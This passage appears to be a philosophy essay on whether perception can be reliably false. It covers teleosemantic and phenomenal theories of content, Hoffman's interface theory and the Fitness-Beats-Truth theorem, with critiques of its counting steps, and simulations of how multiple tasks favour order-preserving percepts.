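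Artiga also argues that the inference is harmless once the theory is spelled out. For a property, being represented in successful conditions is the same as explaining why selection favoured the system, and a property must have existed to explain this. Mendelovici replies with an invented "I'm Psychic Theory", on which she imagines something if and only if it is true. On that theory, "if I imagine it, it is true" amounts to "if it is true, it is true", which is undeniable but gives us no reason to trust her imagination. Her parody works because a theory can't justify the link between representing something and its existence by building that link into its definitions.

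### Whether we know what our experiences represent

Artiga's best reply is that the proof is not easy. According to teleosemantics, a person can't learn what her experience represents just by having it. She may know what seeing red is like, but discovering which property the experience represents takes research into evolution and vision. Scientists will have studied the surfaces of objects extensively before she can say that it represents redness.

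Mendelovici thinks this is too sceptical about introspection. She adds that we can learn what a state represents from its role in a person's thinking. Someone who sees a thing as red will usually infer that it isn't green, call it "red" and judge it similar to certain other things. She points out that defenders of tracking theories also rely on independent knowledge of content. They treat the disjunction problem as a problem because they think a thought about a horse obviously doesn't mean "horse or cow at night".

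This is a good argument that theorists can't assign whatever contents suit their theory. But knowing that an experience represents redness doesn't settle what redness is. Most of the inferences Mendelovici lists would make just as much sense if redness were a type of reflectance. She needs the more specific claim that the experience represents a simple quality that tomatoes lack. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on her 2018 book, *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, she supports this mainly by introspection, since the red quality in experience seems simple and different from any reflectance. A defender of the reflectance view can answer that we can perceive a property without perceiving its nature, just as we can perceive water without perceiving that it contains hydrogen.

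Artiga also says that teleosemantics doesn't rule out colour eliminativism. If scientists found that colour experiences had never tracked anything, the theory would imply that they represent nothing, and so can't be false. Mendelovici objects that if colour eliminativism were true, nobody could then think it, because nobody could have a concept of the colours that don't exist. A more basic problem is that Artiga's case differs from the one colour eliminativists usually accept, in which our experiences do track reflectances. If natural selection favoured the experiences for doing so, teleosemantics implies that they represent reflectances and are mostly true, which eliminativists deny.

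A tracking theorist therefore has to accept that if a useful experience represents anything, it represents a property that exists or used to exist. This is less surprising than it sounds, because for an experience of red, the property might be an untidy group of reflectances rather than the simple redness that eliminativists reject. But she must also accept that introspection can mislead us about what our own experiences represent.

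The philosopher David Bourget suggested to Mendelovici another reply that a tracking theorist could give. The theorist could say that nobody can know the theory is true before knowing that the properties we represent exist. Nobody could then use the theory as an easy proof that colours exist. But its defenders would have to argue that colours are real before they could establish the theory, and examples involving frogs and beavers would not be enough.

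### Errors about angles and circles

Some philosophers have looked to vision science for cases of reliable misrepresentation. Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, uses experiments in which people rotated a line until it seemed to continue one arm of an angle. Their settings showed that they saw a 30° angle as about 33° and a 150° angle as about 147°. Rubner infers that they see a 33° angle as about 36°. If so, the experience of a 33° angle is normally caused by an angle of about 30°, and is never right in normal conditions. In another experiment, ellipses with an aspect ratio of 0.87 looked circular, which suggests that things that look circular normally aren't.

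A change of environment can't explain these errors. According to Rubner, a leading explanation is that vision evolved to fit statistical patterns in natural scenes. That requires a long period in much the same environment, so our ancestors are unlikely to have seen angles correctly before conditions changed.

Rubner lets a state represent a property if something *close* to that property normally causes the state. The theory must also explain why evolution produced an approximate match instead of an exact one. A state could then be slightly wrong even in the conditions that fix its content, which removes the starting point of Mendelovici's argument. This solution works for errors of degree, and Rubner applies it only to spatial properties. It would not help with colour, because no reflectance is close to a simple redness that nothing has.

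In *Reliable color misrepresentation and color vision* (2024), Gatzia argues that colour experience reliably misrepresents. She bases this on evidence that colour vision evolved to make things visible rather than to detect their colours. Mantis shrimps have up to twelve types of light receptor, which led researchers to expect excellent colour vision, but the animals proved poor at telling colours apart. In humans, the rods that work in dim light respond most to short wavelengths, so blue things look brighter than red ones as the light fades. Gatzia thinks this shift helps us see in the dark, even though the objects have not changed.

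This evidence is about the function of colour vision, but Gatzia's conclusion also depends on a claim about what colour experiences represent. If the function of colour vision is to reveal contrasts, a defender of teleosemantics can say that our experiences represent contrasts. Gatzia replies that the visual system creates contrast even between surfaces that reflect equally intense light. But she says these surfaces reflect different wavelengths, so the experience could still represent a real difference between them.

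*Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* defines genuine perception as the ability to pick out the same outside cause under changing conditions. It argues that because this ability contributes to fitness, accuracy can't be separated from fitness. But the benefit shows only that perception tracks something steadily, and its content could still be false. For example, a colour experience that stayed the same in sun and shade would help a driver find her car whether or not anything was coloured.

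### Content that comes from consciousness

Mendelovici explains the false content of colour experience with the *phenomenal intentionality theory*, on which content comes from conscious experience itself rather than from tracking. Seeing a tomato involves an experience with a certain character, and anyone who has that experience thereby represents something red and round, whatever caused it. The theory therefore allows error that is permanent and useful, since an experience can represent something as red even if no red thing has ever existed.

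The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories describes an argument for this kind of content by Terence Horgan and John Tienson. Imagine two people whose experiences are exactly alike, though one sees real things and the other is under an illusion. They seem to share some content, such as that there is a red apple in front of them. Horgan and Tienson argue that what an experience is like depends only on what happens inside the person, so the shared content must depend only on that too. Dretske and Tye disagree because they think what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and so on the person's surroundings.

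The main problem with the theory is that consciousness may not supply enough content. People have beliefs they aren't thinking about, and much of the processing in vision is unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* notes that relatively few philosophers hold the strong version, on which all content comes from consciousness. Mendelovici does, and her book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* answers that we also represent many contents, in a sense, by ascribing them to ourselves. This might cover beliefs that people would claim as their own, but it is harder to apply to a stage of visual processing they have never heard of, or to a frog's detector if the frog isn't conscious.

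The theory also leaves consciousness unexplained. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, note that tracking theories explicitly aim to explain content in natural terms and phenomenal theories do not, but they suggest that a naturalistic approach may still favour phenomenal theories. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) lists what an account of content should explain, including how mental states get content that doesn't derive from other meaningful things and how they can be directed at something false. Mendelovici's theory handles falsity easily, but it explains the source of content only as far as anyone can explain consciousness.

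A philosopher can also accept that conscious experience depends only on what is inside us but deny that this gives it content. According to Mendelovici's *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (2023), David Papineau holds that experiences don't have truth conditions just because of what they are like, and that they also happen to correlate with things in the world. Mendelovici and Papineau disagree about a brain that has spent its life in a vat, receiving all its signals from a computer. In Papineau's description, when the brain experiences a yellow ball, the computer is generally in its "yellow ball" state, so the experience is correct. Mendelovici insists that the brain is mistaken about something, because the real world is nothing like the one it seems to experience.

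## The argument that evolution favours fitness over truth

Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection has left ordinary people as badly mistaken about the world as Mendelovici thinks a brain in a vat is. He thinks our senses evolved because they helped our ancestors to have children, and that senses showing the world as it is would have helped less.

### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, compare perception to a computer desktop. A text file might appear as a blue rectangle in the upper right corner of the screen. The file itself isn't blue or rectangular, and it isn't in the upper right corner of the laptop, but a user can delete it by dragging the rectangle to the bin. The rectangle is more useful to someone editing a paper than a view of the transistors would be. On the interface theory, space and time are our desktop, and physical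 objects are the icons on it.

The theory allows for a world outside the mind. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash say that someone who perceives a lion really perceives one, in the same sense that someone with a headache really has a headache. They think something in the world triggers the experience but almost certainly doesn't resemble a lion.

Hoffman and colleagues argue against a consensus among vision scientists that human perception is mostly accurate because accuracy helped our ancestors survive. David Marr, a founder of the computational study of vision, thought a fly gets very little objective information from its eyes but that people see the real surfaces around them. Hoffman and colleagues ask why people should be an exception.

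Hoffman and his colleagues describe a way of perceiving as a function from W, the possible states of the world, to X, the possible experiences of a creature. Hardly anyone holds the strongest view, that experience matches every aspect of the world exactly. A weaker and more popular view is that experiences need not resemble things but do preserve the world's structure. Hoffman usually calls a perception "veridical" if it preserves this structure, which an interface strategy does not do.

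Many scientists and philosophers agree with Descartes that nothing in bodies resembles our sensations of colour and taste, but think that bodies really do have the shapes and motions we perceive. Hoffman extends Descartes's view of colour to shape, motion and space itself.

### A creature with one cue

The basic mechanism needs only one cue. In Martínez's reconstruction of Hoffman's model, a creature repeatedly chooses among three resources, such as bananas. Each banana has a cue value between 0 and 1 for its colour, from green through yellow to black. The creature's visual system turns this value into one of four signals, ranked from lowest to highest as red, yellow, green and blue. The creature takes the banana with the highest-ranked signal, breaking ties at random. Martínez then used a computer to search for the assignment of signals to cue values that gives the highest average payoff.

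If the payoff equals the cue value, the best code preserves order. It uses blue for the highest values, green for the next highest and so on, and yields an average payoff of 0.736. But real bananas are best when yellow, so Martínez also used a bell-shaped payoff function that peaks at a cue value of 0.5. The best order-preserving code then yields only 0.479. It has to use blue for the peak and everything above it, so the creature will take a black banana with almost no payoff over one with a cue value of 0.3 and a payoff of 0.41.

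The best code of any kind earns 0.675. It uses blue for a narrow band around the peak and each of the other signals for two bands, one on either side. Choosing blindly would earn 0.376, and seeing each banana's exact payoff would earn 0.689. The interface code is therefore nearly perfect for this purpose, even though a creature that sees one blue banana and one green one can't tell which is riper.

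Much of the gap between the two codes comes from the rule for choosing. The creature always prefers the highest-ranked signal, so an order-preserving code can't mark the middle of the range as best. Suppose instead that a creature sees one colour when ripeness is below 0.32, a second between 0.32 and 0.68, and a third above 0.68, and that it prefers the second. This code still preserves the order of ripeness, and the creature earns about 0.63, which closes three quarters of the gap.

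The psychologist John Hummel similarly objected that an order-preserving creature would do as well as its rival if one of its colours were centred on the peak. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that moving the boundaries makes the colours a worse guide to the quantity. If all quantities are equally common, bands of equal width allow the most precise estimates, so any other division gives up some truth for fitness. They are right about precision, but uneven bands still preserve order, and by that standard they are as veridical as even ones.

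### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

A result for one payoff function can't show what evolution favours in general. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a 2017 preprint by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, tries to prove a result for all payoff functions.

In their setting, a creature chooses among several territories, and it knows each one only through a sensory state, x. Various states of the world, w, could have produced x. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each, written P(w|x), from how common w is and how often w produces x. The creature also knows the payoff f(w) of every state of the world. It can use this knowledge in two ways:

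- The "Truth" strategy finds the single likeliest state of the world for each x and looks up its payoff. It chooses the x whose likeliest state has the highest payoff.
- The "Fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff for each x, weighting every possible state by its probability: F(x) = Σ f(w)P(w|x). It chooses the x with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues illustrate the difference with three foods and two signals, which might be smells.

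| Food | How common | Chance of giving signal 1 | Chance of giving signal 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

The overall probability of signal 1 is (1/7 × 1/4) + (3/7 × 3/4) + (3/7 × 1/4), or 13/28, and that of signal 2 is 15/28. Dividing each food's contribution to a signal's total by that total gives the probability of that food once the creature has received the signal.

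| | Food A | Food B | Food C | Likeliest food and its payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | B, 4 | (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5 |
| Signal 2 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | C, 3 | (20 + 4 + 9)/5 = 6.6 |

A creature that uses the Truth strategy treats signal 1 as food B and signal 2 as food C. Since B is worth more than C, it chooses signal 1 and gets 5 on average. A creature that uses Fitness-only chooses signal 2 and gets 6.6. If the two kinds competed for these foods, the Fitness-only creatures would be expected to drive the Truth creatures to extinction.

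Prakash and colleagues state in their theorem that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of sensory states. The probability is over all possible payoff functions and all ways of making some states more common than others. A strategy that strictly dominates another eventually replaces it in a very large population.

| Number of sensory states | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
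|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the probability | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

A probability can't be negative, so the bound is uninformative for a creature with two sensory states, like the one in the example.

The proof has three steps. The first is that Truth can't have a higher average payoff than Fitness-only when each gets its first choice, because Fitness-only picks the territory with the highest average payoff.

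In the second step, two creatures compete by taking turns to choose a territory, and the one that goes second chooses from what is left. Suppose the two strategies have different favourites. Against a Fitness-only opponent, another Fitness-only creature gets the best territory half the time and the second best otherwise, whereas a Truth creature gets its own favourite, which is second best at most. Against a Truth opponent, a Fitness-only creature always gets the best territory, and another Truth creature does not. So Fitness-only dominates whenever the favourites differ.

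The last step is to count how often the favourites are the same. With n sensory states, the strategies can agree in n ways. Prakash and colleagues divide this by n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs of territories, which gives 2/(n − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the bound.

The journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), says in its abstract that the theorem applies if we assume that perception involves inference to states of the objective world. The authors reject that assumption, so they are arguing that their opponents' own view of perception leads to problems.

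### Betting on the likeliest state

Someone who thinks rain is unlikely may still take an umbrella, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing. A creature that uses Truth can't weigh outcomes this way. As *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* notes, Truth ignores every state except the most likely one. In the food example, signal 2 comes with a one in five chance of the excellent food A, but the creature acts as if there were no chance, so it would choose signal 1 even if food A were worth 2,000.

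Fitness-only does better because it uses more information about the world. To work out that signal 2 is worth 6.6, a creature has to know how likely each food is, given that signal. Suppose a third creature's perception aimed only to get these probabilities right, and the creature then chose the option with the best average payoff. It would always make the same choices as Fitness-only, so it would also choose signal 2 and get 6.6. Its perceptions would also be more informative than those of a creature that uses Truth. The example shows a disadvantage of discarding information, not of perceiving accurately.

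Prakash and colleagues chose the most likely state because guessing it gives the best chance of being exactly right. They could also point out that we see one scene at a time, not a blur of possible scenes, which makes a single best guess seem a fair model of perception. They raise this point as an objection to their own Fitness-only strategy, and reply that it is only a fact about experience and doesn't support the idea that perception estimates the true state of the world. They think perception can usefully be modelled as inference, but that the inference takes place among a creature's own representations and doesn't extend to the objective world. They let both strategies make inferences about the world only so that the two could compete directly.

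That is a legitimate way to argue, but it works only against an opponent who thinks that perception passes on a single best guess and that action relies on nothing else. A person who sees one scene can still see it more or less clearly, and someone who half sees a snake in the grass will usually step back.

### How often the two strategies agree

The counting step contains a mistake. The number n(n − 1)/2 counts pairs of *different* territories, so it leaves out the cases in which the strategies agree. With two sensory states, there are two ways to agree but only one such pair, which gives a "probability" of agreement of 2 and a bound of −1. If the two choices were unrelated, the strategies would agree in n of n² equally likely combinations. The probability that they differ would be 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten sensory states instead of 0.78.

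This mistake and a second one each make the theorem weaker than it needed to be. When both creatures have the same favourite, the preprint calculates Truth's payoff as if each had an even chance of going first, but calculates Fitness-only's payoff as if Truth always went first. If both calculations use an even chance, Fitness-only never does worse than Truth.

A more serious problem is that the two strategies' choices are related. Both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities, and the average that Fitness-only calculates includes the payoff of the likeliest state, which is the only state Truth considers. For a creature with ten sensory states, each of which occurs in exactly one state of the world, the likeliest state is the only possible one, and the average payoff is just the payoff of that state. The two strategies then make the same choice for every payoff function, so Fitness-only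 never strictly dominates, although the bound implies that it should do so at least 78 per cent of the time.

The strategies will also tend to agree when a creature's senses leave little doubt about the state of the world, unless some unlikely state has an extreme payoff. Treating the strategies' choices as unrelated is reasonable only if each sensory state covers many states of the world and the payoffs of those states follow no pattern. Prakash and colleagues assume something like this. They describe payoffs and probabilities as "pretty much arbitrary", and allow payoffs to differ sharply between neighbouring states.

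### Payoffs without a pattern

In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) explicitly state the assumption that payoffs are arbitrary. They argue that natural selection favours order-preserving perception only if the payoff function preserves order, and then count how many payoff functions do.

If each of n states of the world can have any of m payoffs, there are mⁿ possible payoff functions. Excluding those that never reach the highest payoff leaves mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ. Of these, 2(n + m − 2)!/((m − 1)!(n − 1)!) preserve or exactly reverse the order of the states. With five states and five payoffs, that is 140 of 2,101, or about 7 per cent. With ten of each, it is about one in 67,000, and the share approaches zero as the numbers grow. Similar theorems cover the mathematical structures behind symmetry, rotation and probability. The paper concludes that the probability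 of perceiving any of these structures accurately is zero.

These are probabilities only if every payoff function is equally likely. Two nearly equal amounts of water would then be no more alike in their effects on an animal than a drop and a flood. The paper's own examples of oxygen and blood glucose don't fit this assumption, since an intermediate amount is best and too little or too much is harmful. With ten states and ten payoffs, only about one function in 1,400 has a single peak like this, even counting those that only rise or only fall, and this share also approaches zero. By the same reasoning, oxygen's kind of payoff function would be almost impossible.

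The paper replies that counting every function equally is the standard unbiased method, and that anyone who prefers another must show that the logic of natural selection requires it. But the reason to expect a pattern comes from chemistry and physiology. A slightly larger drink usually has a slightly larger effect on the body, regardless of natural selection.

This objection shows only that we can't work out the probability of veridical perception by counting functions. It doesn't show that perception preserves order, because payoffs with a single peak don't preserve order either. The paper also argues that if payoff functions came close to preserving real structure, they would come equally close to preserving countless structures that the world doesn't have. This is a good reason not to infer a particular structure from usefulness alone, but it isn't evidence that perception is far from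 the truth.

The count also covers only one payoff function at a time. Real animals use the same senses for many purposes, and Dalla Riva's recent preprint, *Between Interface and Truth*, treats Hoffman's results as the special case of a creature with a single task. A related paper, Angelucci's *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, considers information that puts an organism at a disadvantage at first but increases its fitness in the long run.

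### What the signals mean

Jonathan Cohen's objection would apply even if all the mathematics were right. *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (Cohen, 2015) argues that we can't tell whether a state is false until we know what it represents. The blue rectangle on the desktop would be false if it meant that the laptop contained a blue, rectangular file. But its makers and users take it to mean that a certain text file is stored on the laptop, which is true.

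He makes the same point about a simulation in which Hoffman and colleagues had robots collect drink cans. Each square of a grid held between 0 and 10 cans, and a robot saw it as either red or green. The payoff rose from 0 for an empty square to 10 for five cans, then fell back to 0 for ten. Simulated genes determined which numbers of cans looked red and what the robot did in response to each colour, and the most successful robots passed on their genes. After 500 generations, the surviving robots saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and all other squares in the other. The average payoff was 0.5 for the first group of squares and about 6.6 for the second.

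Hoffman and colleagues think these robots fail to perceive the truth, because their colours don't preserve the order of the numbers. Cohen answers that the colours correctly represent whether a square is worth visiting. In his view, the simulations only compare accurate representations of payoffs with accurate representations of quantities, and he finds it unsurprising that the first kind wins. None of the simulations includes a strategy that represents payoffs *falsely*, and Cohen sees no reason to think such a strategy would do well.

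Hoffman responded in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), arguing that we often detect errors without knowing any contents. A logician can see that an argument is invalid without knowing what its sentences mean, and an engineer can correct errors in a message without being able to read it. Cohen replied that nobody in this dispute thinks our perceptions are *logically* contradictory. As for messages, he pointed out that how much information a signal carries depends on which differences we count. If four cans and five cans count as different, the robots' colours lose information, but if we count only whether a square is worth visiting, they lose none.

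Another weakness of the comparison with messages is that an error-correcting code can show that a message changed on its way, but not that the original was true. For example, a telegram reporting a victory that never happened is false even if every letter arrives intact.

Hoffman also denied that the winning creatures represent payoffs accurately. He said that payoffs depend on the organism and would cease to exist if it did, so they are not objective features of the world. Cohen answered that his having a hand also depends on an organism, and he can still perceive correctly that he has one. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives a better reply, which is that evolution requires a creature to be only a little fitter than its competitors. A simple rule of thumb may be enough for that, so perception may not represent payoffs accurately either. This is plausible, but a rule of thumb that makes a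 creature fitter than its competitors will usually be roughly right about payoffs, and a roughly right representation is very different from an illusion.

Hoffman also said that by "veridical" he meant a mapping that preserves the structure of the world, and that the probability of such a mapping is zero. Cohen replied that accurate perception doesn't require one. Surfaces with different reflectances can look the same colour, and we can't see very small differences in size, but few people conclude that vision tells us nothing true about colour or size. When Hoffman repeated that structure-preserving mappings are improbable, Cohen said that this didn't answer his objection if accuracy doesn't depend on them.

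Cohen is right that the models don't show that the signals are false, because they don't assign contents to them. But we don't have to accept his own assignment either. On theories that derive content from benefits, such as Millikan's, the robots' colours plausibly represent payoffs and are nearly always correct. On Mendelovici's theory, content comes from conscious experience, and our experience of a lion seems to be of a large animal at a certain place, not of a low payoff. If the world contains no animals or places, that experience is false, however useful it is. Hoffman could therefore reach his conclusion using a theory like Mendelovici's, but he would need reasons to accept that theory that evolutionary games don't provide.

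Cohen also questions whether selection could favour representing payoffs *instead of* other things. Dragonflies look for water in which to lay eggs by detecting horizontal polarisation, a real property of light, although this sometimes leads them to oil slicks and shiny tombstones. Cohen thinks animals generally detect what is good for them in this way, by detecting properties such as colour and shape. If so, selection for detecting what is good for them is also selection for detecting those properties.

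### Learning about evolution through the senses

People learned about evolution from fossils, animals and the results of breeding. If all of these are icons, it is hard to see why anyone should trust a theory based on them. Jeremy Stafford-Deitsch, a reader of Leiter Reports, accused Hoffman of using evolution to reach conclusions that undermine his own belief in it. Hummel's Psychonomic Society commentary, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, also calls Hoffman's theory self-contradictory.

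Hoffman and his co-authors answer that their argument requires only the abstract core of Darwin's theory, which they call Universal Darwinism. A population will change in predictable ways wherever its members vary, some variants do better than others, and the successful ones are retained. This applies to songs and computer programs as well as animals, and it assumes nothing about DNA or physical organisms.

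That answer defends the mathematics but not its application to us. We can work out by logic what effects selection has if it occurs, but we learned by observation that it produced human vision. If observation shows us only icons, we need another reason to think that whatever lies behind them also varies and competes. Pendaran Roberts, another reader, made this point and extended the objection to reasoning. If selection favours useful perception over true perception, it might also favour useful mathematics over true mathematics, and then we couldn't trust the theorem. Roberts reports that Hoffman and colleagues suggest selection may favour accurate mathematics. He replies that we would have to test this using the same mathematics whose accuracy is in question.

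Hoffman could avoid contradicting himself by assuming evolution only for the sake of argument. His opponents believe both that evolution happened and that it explains why our senses are accurate. If he showed that the second belief doesn't follow from the first, he would refute their explanation. But this would not show that the interface theory is true, because other possibilities would remain, including that our senses are accurate for some other reason.

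Hoffman's group has a similar difficulty with evidence from psychology. Perceived loudness increases with the amplitude of a sound. For a 3,000-hertz tone, it is proportional to the amplitude raised to the power 0.67, so the order of the sensations matches the order of the amplitudes. Experiments have found laws of the same form for other sensations, including brightness, heaviness and warmth, so these senses also seem to preserve order. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* answers that scientists also rely on perception to read their instruments, so such laws may relate one kind of perception to another rather than to the world.

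If that answer is right, it also applies to the evidence for the interface theory. Scientists used instruments to discover that too much oxygen is harmful, and we know a dragonfly has gone to the wrong place because we can see it has landed on a tombstone. We can't dismiss measurements that suggest our senses are accurate while relying on those that suggest the opposite.

### From choosing food to space and time

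The theorem's claim that, given the same information, a creature does at least as well by choosing the option with the best average payoff as by betting on the most likely state still holds despite these objections. Creatures using either strategy have the same senses. In the three-food example, the two creatures receive identical signals and differ only in how they choose between them. So the theorem compares two ways of making decisions, and by itself doesn't imply anything about which senses will evolve.

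The one-cue model and the robots are more relevant, because the way of perceiving can change in them. But the robots' world is a grid, and they succeed by picking up cans at definite places on it. A code that scrambles the order of quantities, such as 2 cans and 9 cans, still leaves the cans' locations intact. A conclusion about space would require a model of creatures whose world has no spatial layout, and a demonstration that selection would make them perceive one.

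Hoffman and colleagues have a separate theorem meant to explain how we could predict what we will see next without seeing the world as it is. They call it the Invention of Space-Time Theorem or the Invention of Symmetry Theorem. According to Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, a creature's perceptions can have a rich structure, and can change predictably as the creature acts, even if the world has no such structure. It follows only that the world has at least a certain number of states.

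The theorem shows only that the world might lack space, not that it does. Similarly, a stopped clock that reads three o'clock is no evidence of the time, but it might still be three o'clock. The 2017 preprint concludes, modestly, that we have no logical basis for attributing the structure of our experience to the world. Elsewhere, Hoffman and his co-authors make the much stronger claim that space, time and physical objects are the wrong terms for describing reality. Even completely refuting the evolutionary argument for accurate perception would not establish that claim.

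They use physics to support the stronger claim. In their reply to Hummel, they say that the interface theory makes falsifiable predictions. It predicts that physicists will find something more fundamental than space and time, that no object has a definite position or spin when nobody is observing it, and that neurons cause none of our behaviour, because neurons are icons too. To support the prediction about unobserved objects, they cite an experiment on pairs of electrons 1.3 kilometres apart.

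Quantum theory already predicted the results of such experiments without any assumptions about evolution or perception, so those results don't favour the interface theory over ordinary physics. Even if space turned out not to be fundamental, it wouldn't have to be an illusion. Temperature isn't fundamental, since it depends on the motion of molecules, but a thermometer that reads 25°C in water at 25°C is still correct.

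## When usefulness requires accuracy

Hoffman's creatures have one cue and one payoff function, so the value of the cue determines a thing's payoff. A code that sorts things by payoff therefore discards nothing the creatures could use. Most animals have several senses and many tasks, and a code that suits one task can discard information they need for another. In such animals, selection for usefulness alone can favour states that preserve some of the world's structure.

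### Cues that an animal has to combine

Some bark beetles use a tree's smell and bark colour to decide whether to feed and breed in it. Neither cue alone is enough to show whether the tree is suitable. In a model Martínez bases on these beetles, a beetle chooses among three trees, each with a smell strength between 0 and 1. The payoff follows a bell curve that peaks at a smell strength of 0.2 if the bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both cases. Dark and light bark are equally common.

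The beetle's sense of smell turns each odour strength into one of four ranked signals, as in the one-cue model. The part of the beetle that chooses a tree also has information about the colour of the bark, but the part that produces the signals does not.

| Code for the smell | Tree the beetle chooses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code fitted to light bark only | highest signal | 0.395 |
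| Interface code fitted to both payoff curves | highest signal | 0.438 |
| Order-preserving code | lowest signal on dark bark, highest on light | 0.661 |

The first code fails whenever the bark is dark. The second gives its top signal to smells near 0.2 and near 0.8. Suppose a beetle among dark trees finds one smell of 0.2, which is worth 1, and one of 0.8, which is worth almost nothing. Both produce the top signal, so the beetle chooses at random and gets 0.5 on average. The sense of smell can't avoid this by signalling the payoff, because the payoff depends on the bark. Signalling the average payoff over both kinds of bark wouldn't help either, since it is about 0.5 for each smell. But if the signal reflects the strength of the smell, the part that chooses can combine it with the bark colour and find the better tree every time.

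The order-preserving code had an advantage even when the two contexts weren't opposites. When Martínez moved the peaks closer together, the code kept that advantage until they were about 0.15, or one standard deviation, apart. An interface code was better only when the two curves mostly overlapped.

However, his comparison changes two things at once, because only the beetle with the order-preserving code adjusts its choice to the bark. Suppose a beetle with a scrambled code could do this too. One signal could mark smells between 0.075 and 0.325, a second could mark all other smells below 0.5, and the remaining two could mirror these above 0.5. This code doesn't preserve order, since the second signal covers smells on both sides of the first signal's range. Yet a beetle that ranked the four signals differently for each kind of bark would earn about 0.65 with it, nearly as much as the 0.661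 in the table. The beetle has to avoid confusing weak smells with strong ones, but it has little need to keep the weak smells in order.

The pressure to preserve order also ends once the beetle has combined its cues. After that, it could represent only how good each tree is. Hoffman could accept the model and say that conscious perception comes after that point. To answer him, we need a reason why a percept that already combines several cues should still preserve order. The reason may be that an animal uses the same percept for many different things.

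### One percept for many goals

Berke and colleagues return to the frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty water, and suppose it also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. A code that marks moderate saltiness is ideal for laying eggs but doesn't help the frog find food.

The threshold code (green above 6) and the band code (green only from 4 to 8) from the first section show why. The table below gives the average payoff of each colour when the same payoff curve peaks at 3, 6 or 9.

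| Peak of the payoff curve | Threshold code: red | Threshold code: green | Band code: red | Band code: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.3 | 0.4 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 11 | 9.2 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 17.6 | 9 | 9.2 |

The band code is excellent for the middle task and almost useless for the other two. The threshold code is poor for the middle task, but a creature using it does very well at the other two if it prefers red for one and green for the other.

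Berke and colleagues argue that an animal's fitness depends on how useful a thing is when the animal has to act, so perception fitted to the average of all the payoff functions could serve it poorly. If a creature has only the tasks that peak at 3 and 9, the average payoff lies between 7.5 and 10 for every quantity. A code fitted to that average would barely help with either task.

To see what selection would favour, Berke and colleagues simulated generations of 1,000 creatures. Each creature inherited a list that assigned red or green to each of the 11 quantities. It then made 100 choices, each among two to eleven different quantities and with a payoff function drawn from a fixed set. The creature knew which function applied, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and chose something of that colour. More successful creatures had more offspring, and each of the 11 colours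 in an offspring's list had a one in a thousand chance of switching. Berke and colleagues excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall, because those trivially favour order-preserving codes.

They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each size of the set.

| Number of payoff functions | 1 | 5 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which an order-preserving code was the most common | 8% | 12% | more than half | 97% |

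About 99 per cent of the initial random codes scrambled the order. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of the creatures in the final generations had codes that split the range into one block of five quantities and one of six. Another 11 per cent had codes that differed from one of these only in the colour of the quantity at one end of the range.

The variety of tasks matters more than their number. Berke and colleagues drew the payoff functions at random, so many of the two hundred tasks were nearly the same. In further simulations, they used only two functions and varied how much the curves overlapped. Scrambled codes won 90 per cent of the runs when the curves were almost identical. Order-preserving codes won 91 per cent when the curves overlapped by about half, and every run when they overlapped by only about a tenth.

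### Why the percept has to stay the same

A simulated creature can change which colour it prefers, but not which quantities look red. If it could change both, it could use one interface code for laying eggs and another for finding food. The world would then look different to it whenever its goal changed, and none of its codes would have to preserve order.

Berke and colleagues think that goals and beliefs don't change what people see. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments seemed to show that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, but the effect vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for wearing the backpack. Many psychologists still think that goals and beliefs can change what we see, so Berke and colleagues argue only that if goals can't change percepts, then an animal with many different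 goals needs percepts that preserve order.

Perception can also avoid the pressure to be accurate if it has more dimensions than there are tasks. If a frog saw the saltiness of water as both a hue and a brightness, the hue could indicate how suitable the water is for eggs and the brightness how suitable it is for food. Berke and colleagues accept this, and limit their conclusion to animals whose tasks far outnumber the dimensions of their perception. They suggest the interface theory might be right about a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung.

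The simulations also support less than the phrase "order-preserving" suggests. With only two colours, a code preserves order if each colour covers an unbroken run of quantities. A creature with eleven colours, one for each quantity, could learn the payoff of every colour for every task and choose perfectly, even if the colours had no natural order or an order unrelated to the quantities. The simulated creatures benefit because similar quantities share a colour. A whole series of experiences would match the order of the quantities only if the match had some further use, such as letting an animal guess the payoff of an unfamiliar shade from the payoffs of similar shades.

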